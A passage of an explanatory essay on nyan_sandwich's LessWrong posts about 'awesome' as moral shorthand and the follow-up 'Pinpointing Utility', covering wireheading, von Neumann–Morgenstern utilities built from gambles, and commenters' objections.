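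The philosopher Robert Nozick made the dispute famous in 1974 with his experience machine, which would give people whatever experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. The thread mostly repeats that argument. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay that tries to make a good case for beings who are happy all the time, objects that people use wireheading to end conversations about hedonism, and suggests that some reject hedonism because doing so looks sophisticated. That may well be true of some people, but it doesn't make the machine any more appealing to someone who wants to discover things. The essay's wireheads have changed how their minds produce reward, as the magic cake pill would on a smaller scale. Such a change would presumably also end the festival-goer's boredom with squids.

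The awesomeness pill adds a question about other people to the old argument. The defender had said that the objection about starving children was moot, because there probably won't be any by the time such pills exist. A commenter called this "a key assumption" and asked "why not wirehead?" if nothing one does can affect whether a child starves, or whether anyone else gains or loses. But some people would object to living in such a world, because they want to be able to affect how much good and bad others get. One could deceive these people with a simulation in which they seem to help, or alter them so that they no longer want to help, but the commenter didn't see why anyone ought to do either.

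The defender preferred to deceive people who want to help others, so that they wouldn't fret that everyone had already been helped. The defender would want the same treatment, and assumed that truth wasn't a terminal value for the people being deceived. That assumption is probably false for the people the objection was about. Someone who wants to feed children doesn't get what they want from a convincing impression of fed children, even if every real child has already eaten. The defender agreed that nobody should be given the pill while real children are still hungry and that person could help, since they wouldn't wirehead anyone whose help other people could use.

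## How "awesome" was used afterwards

The arguments over squids and pills were partly about how much better one outcome is than another, but "Is this awesome?" is a yes-or-no question. nyan_sandwich addressed degrees of awesomeness in *Pinpointing Utility*, posted on 1 February 2013, less than four weeks after the original post. nyan_sandwich again imagined that a wizard had turned the reader into a whale, but this time asked how awesome that was, gave the answer "10.3 Awesomes", and asked readers to stop and work out what that could mean.

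### How gambles fix the numbers

On its own it means nothing. The explanation relies on a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern about people whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions. They can compare any two gambles. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C. If they rank B between A and C, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good to them as B. Mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, at the same odds, doesn't change which one they prefer.

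For anyone like this, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that they always prefer the gamble with the highest expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

The numbers come from the person's choices. Suppose somebody prefers a day as a whale to a day with an orgasm, and a day with an orgasm to an ordinary day. We can set the ordinary day at 0 and the whale day at 1, though any two numbers would work as long as the better day gets the higher one. We then offer the person either a certain day with an orgasm or a gamble that gives them a whale day if they win and an ordinary day if they lose, and adjust the chance of winning until they have no preference between the two options. In nyan_sandwich's example this happens at 1/400. The gamble is worth 1/400 × 1 + 399/400 × 0, or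 0.0025, so the day with an orgasm is also worth 0.0025.

Somebody else could set the ordinary day at 0 and the orgasm day at 1, which puts the whale at 400. Or they could keep the same unit and set the whale at 0, which puts the ordinary day at −400 and the orgasm day at −399. nyan_sandwich imagined a reader objecting that this last scale makes normal life terribly unpleasant, but changing the scale doesn't make life worse, just as switching from Fahrenheit to Celsius doesn't make a room colder. All three scales describe the same preferences, and on all three the whale is 400 times as far above an ordinary day as the orgasm is. A reader can't make sense of "10.3 Awesomes" without knowing which outcome counts as zero and which difference counts as one.

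The numbers only describe which gambles a person would take, but nyan_sandwich argued that they are still useful because some choices limit which others are consistent with them. Suppose a tasty sandwich appeals to somebody exactly as much as a 1/500 chance of a whale day, and also exactly as much as a 30% chance of sun in place of the usual rain. The sandwich is then worth 1/500 of a whale day and 0.3 of a sunny day, so a sunny day must be worth 1/150 of a whale day. Someone who would choose a guaranteed sunny day over a 1/100 chance of being a whale for a day has made a mistake somewhere, or has preferences that break one of the four conditions.

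### Two orgasms

A day as a whale is "400 orgasms better" than an ordinary day, but nyan_sandwich would not choose 400 orgasms instead, and expected to be tired of them by the fifteenth. The unit is the difference between a day with no orgasm and a day with one. The theorem gives a utility to each whole outcome, and a day with two orgasms is a different outcome from a day with one.

A commenter turned this into a joke about a person who refuses sex because they have a 1/399 chance of being a whale. When their partner offers two orgasms, the person answers, "Sorry, my utility function isn't linear in orgasms!" The user deathpigeon replied that two are surely better than one, so the person should hold out for at least a 1/398 chance.

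With the ordinary day at 0 and the whale at 1, a 1/399 chance of the whale is worth about 0.002506, barely more than the 0.0025 for one orgasm. To refuse two orgasms for that chance, a person must think the second adds less than 0.25% as much as the first. nyan_sandwich rightly called this "pretty intense nonlinearity". With deathpigeon's figure of 1/398, the second would have to add only about 0.5% as much as the first.

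The theorem doesn't require the second orgasm to be worth as much as the first, or even to be worth having. If it were worth as much, two would be worth 0.005, the same as a 1/200 chance of being a whale. The only way to find out what two are worth is to offer the person a choice between a day with two orgasms and various chances of being a whale. If they are indifferent at 1/250, two orgasms are worth 0.004 and the second has added 0.0015.

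One commenter thought the method failed for people who dislike risk. They proposed comparing 400 guaranteed orgasm days with one whale day, then subtracting something for the unpleasantness of gambling. But a person's choices between gambles already reflect their dislike of risk. A cautious person might want a 1/100 chance of a whale day before giving up a guaranteed orgasm day, which would make the orgasm day worth 0.01 on their scale. Subtracting a penalty afterwards would count their caution twice.

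### Awesomeness in hell

The follow-up also answers a commenter on the original post, who had written that "Morality needs a concept of awfulness as well as awesomeness", because people in the depths of hell still have choices to make. nyan_sandwich imagined three options there: a date with Satan that involves helping to torture souls, a month as a whale roasting in a lake of fire, and a universe turned into paperclips. The date is the best option, so it gets 1, while the lake of fire gets about 0.999 and the paperclips get 0. Someone in hell would pick the option with the highest number, just as they would if the options were two sandwiches and a handful of dirt. nyan_sandwich concluded that anyone using this kind of utility needs no separate concept of awfulness.

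This is right about choosing, because the best option is still the one to pick whether all the options are good or all are terrible. But hardly anybody would call the date with Satan awesome, so by this point the word has lost its ordinary meaning.

A commenter found it odd to call the date clearly best and then put the lake of fire only 0.1% behind it. The gap looks small because the paperclips are so bad, but it is probably far too large. nyan_sandwich also gave rough estimates of the quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how good they are) lost in each case: 1 for the date, 50 for the fire and five trillion for the paperclips. A score of 0.999 for the fire means being indifferent between the fire and a gamble with a 1/1,000 chance of the paperclips and the date otherwise. That gamble loses about five billion life years on average, against 50 for the fire. For someone who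 wants to lose as few life years as possible, the gap should be about 100 million times smaller.

nyan_sandwich admitted that the two sets of figures didn't quite match, and that 0.999 might be the result of scope insensitivity, the tendency to react about as strongly to a huge harm as to a much smaller one. The example is a good advertisement for gambles and a poor one for gut feelings. "Is this awesome?" would never have exposed the error.

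### A different concept

The follow-up gives a clear meaning to the claim that one outcome is much more awesome than another, and a person still has to consult their intuitions to decide which gambles they would take. In most other respects, it replaces "awesome" with a different concept rather than making it more precise.

The original test was to picture an outcome and see how one felt about it, but the follow-up forbids treating a utility as a feeling. nyan_sandwich compared utilities to radioactive material and said the only safe ways to handle them are to compare them or to average them over a gamble. When a commenter admitted getting angrier about a turtle thrown against a wall than about genocides, somebody replied, "Ooops, you tried to feel a utility." Another commenter thought "Awesomes" were an even worse unit than the usual "utils", because it is easier to experience an Awesome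 by accident.

Utility also leaves out the moral content. A person who loved cruelty could meet all four conditions, and their utilities would be as well defined as anyone else's. In a separate discussion, nyan_sandwich agreed that people need a theory of what is good before they can assign utilities, and recommended "Morality is Awesome" as a half-baked but practically useful one. On that account, the two posts serve different purposes, and using the same word in both can easily confuse readers.

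One commenter made this complaint directly, writing that "awesome" is an emotional reaction, whereas utility is a technical concept, and that nobody should assume they are the same. nyan_sandwich called this a good point and added that "awesome" isn't necessarily "good" either. This concession is surprising, since the post had recommended the word because it already refers to what "good" is supposed to refer to.

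The same commenter asked how morality could be, in the follow-up's words, "an adult problem, not suited for mere mortals like me" if people already know how to tell what is awesome. nyan_sandwich replied that awesomeness is the simplest effective pointer to morality, but that the morality it points to is inconsistent and changeable. Working out in detail what is awesome would be incredibly hard, nyan_sandwich said, but most people could do better than usual just by using the word. This claim is more modest than the original one and easier to believe.

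The critic also asked what the word could offer someone like Brian Tomasik, whose morality, as the critic described it, is mostly about reducing suffering and not about whales and starships. nyan_sandwich thought Tomasik needed "awesomeism" but had no interest in pushing it. The word is not morally neutral, because it suits people who like starships better than people who worry about suffering.

The follow-up also weakens the claim that "awesome" is implicitly consequentialist. When the critic said that having a utility function implies consequentialism, nyan_sandwich accepted this only "in some degenerate sense", because a utility function can take into account which rules a person followed. Someone could rank a world in which they break one promise below a world in which five other people break theirs, and still maximise expected utility. nyan_sandwich suggested that we might need a new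 word for the view that rules don't matter.

### Objections to the numbers

Other commenters doubted that real people have utilities at all. One described a chain of preferences about torture. They would rather have some number of people tortured for a given time than 1,000 times as many tortured for one second less. They also preferred a given torture to a very slightly milder one for many more people. Enough of these steps lead from one person tortured for 50 years to a vast number of people who each feel a slight, momentary pain. The commenter prefers the earlier option at every step, yet prefers the momentary pains to the 50 years of torture. Utilities can't represent these preferences, because the first option would need both a higher and a lower utility than the last. Asked to choose from the whole chain, the commenter said they would probably pick the momentary pains, while still thinking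 the option just before them was better.

*Pinpointing Utility* allows people to keep inconsistent preferences. nyan_sandwich wrote that the wish for consistent preferences is "just another intuition, to be weighed against the rest", and that removing an inconsistency might mean losing something valuable.

Another commenter raised the problem of not knowing what one would like. Being a gryphon might be as awesome as being a whale, but few people know what either is like. Part of this is ordinary uncertainty, which a person can handle by treating "I become a whale and love it" and "I become a whale and hate it" as separate outcomes with separate probabilities. Uncertainty about one's own values is harder to handle. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that they ought to care only about carrots or only about apples. If a carrot scores 1 on the first view and an apple scores 1 on the second,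 the two tie. But the scale of each view is arbitrary, so the apple could just as well score 1,000, which would make it the better choice by far. nyan_sandwich later reported working out a general solution with a friend, but it still needed moral philosophy to settle how much weight each view gets.

nyan_sandwich also held that this kind of utility can't be compared across people. If one person gives a universe 10 and another gives it 1,000, the second person doesn't necessarily like it more. Concern for others, nyan_sandwich concluded, has to enter through what each person prefers. A commenter pointed to the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that judging outcomes for a whole society requires some comparisons between people, though limited ones may be enough. *Pinpointing Utility* leaves this problem to moral philosophy, so it doesn't help people with different ideas of an awesome universe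 reach agreement.

### Whether the word caught on

Some readers were already giving up the word in the comments on the follow-up. One wrote that the more they thought about awesomeness as a stand-in for moral reasoning, the more it looked like "the original painful exercise of rationality". Someone replied that it was better not to analyse it in words. The reader answered that it was too late, because the trick might work for people who never examine it, but everyone in the discussion now had. Someone else objected that this was generalising from one example, since many LessWrong users seemed to have examined the idea and still found it useful.

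Later LessWrong pages that link to the follow-up, *Pinpointing Utility*, are mostly about utility. A list of them has twelve entries, eleven from 2013 and one from September 2020. They include a post denying that people have a utility function, a proposal to say "degrees utility" instead of "utils", and an argument that "zero sum" is a misnomer. None of the titles mentions awesomeness. Clear cases of people other than nyan_sandwich adopting "awesome" as a moral shorthand are hard to find, and the word is so common that its use alone doesn't show that a writer took it from the post. Riggle, for instance, was explaining slang that people were using well before 2013.

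Some LessWrong users who grew tired of "utility" went back to "good". In the comments on *Against utility functions*, one suggested keeping "utility function" for computer programs and thought "good / better / the best" would probably work well enough for human beings.
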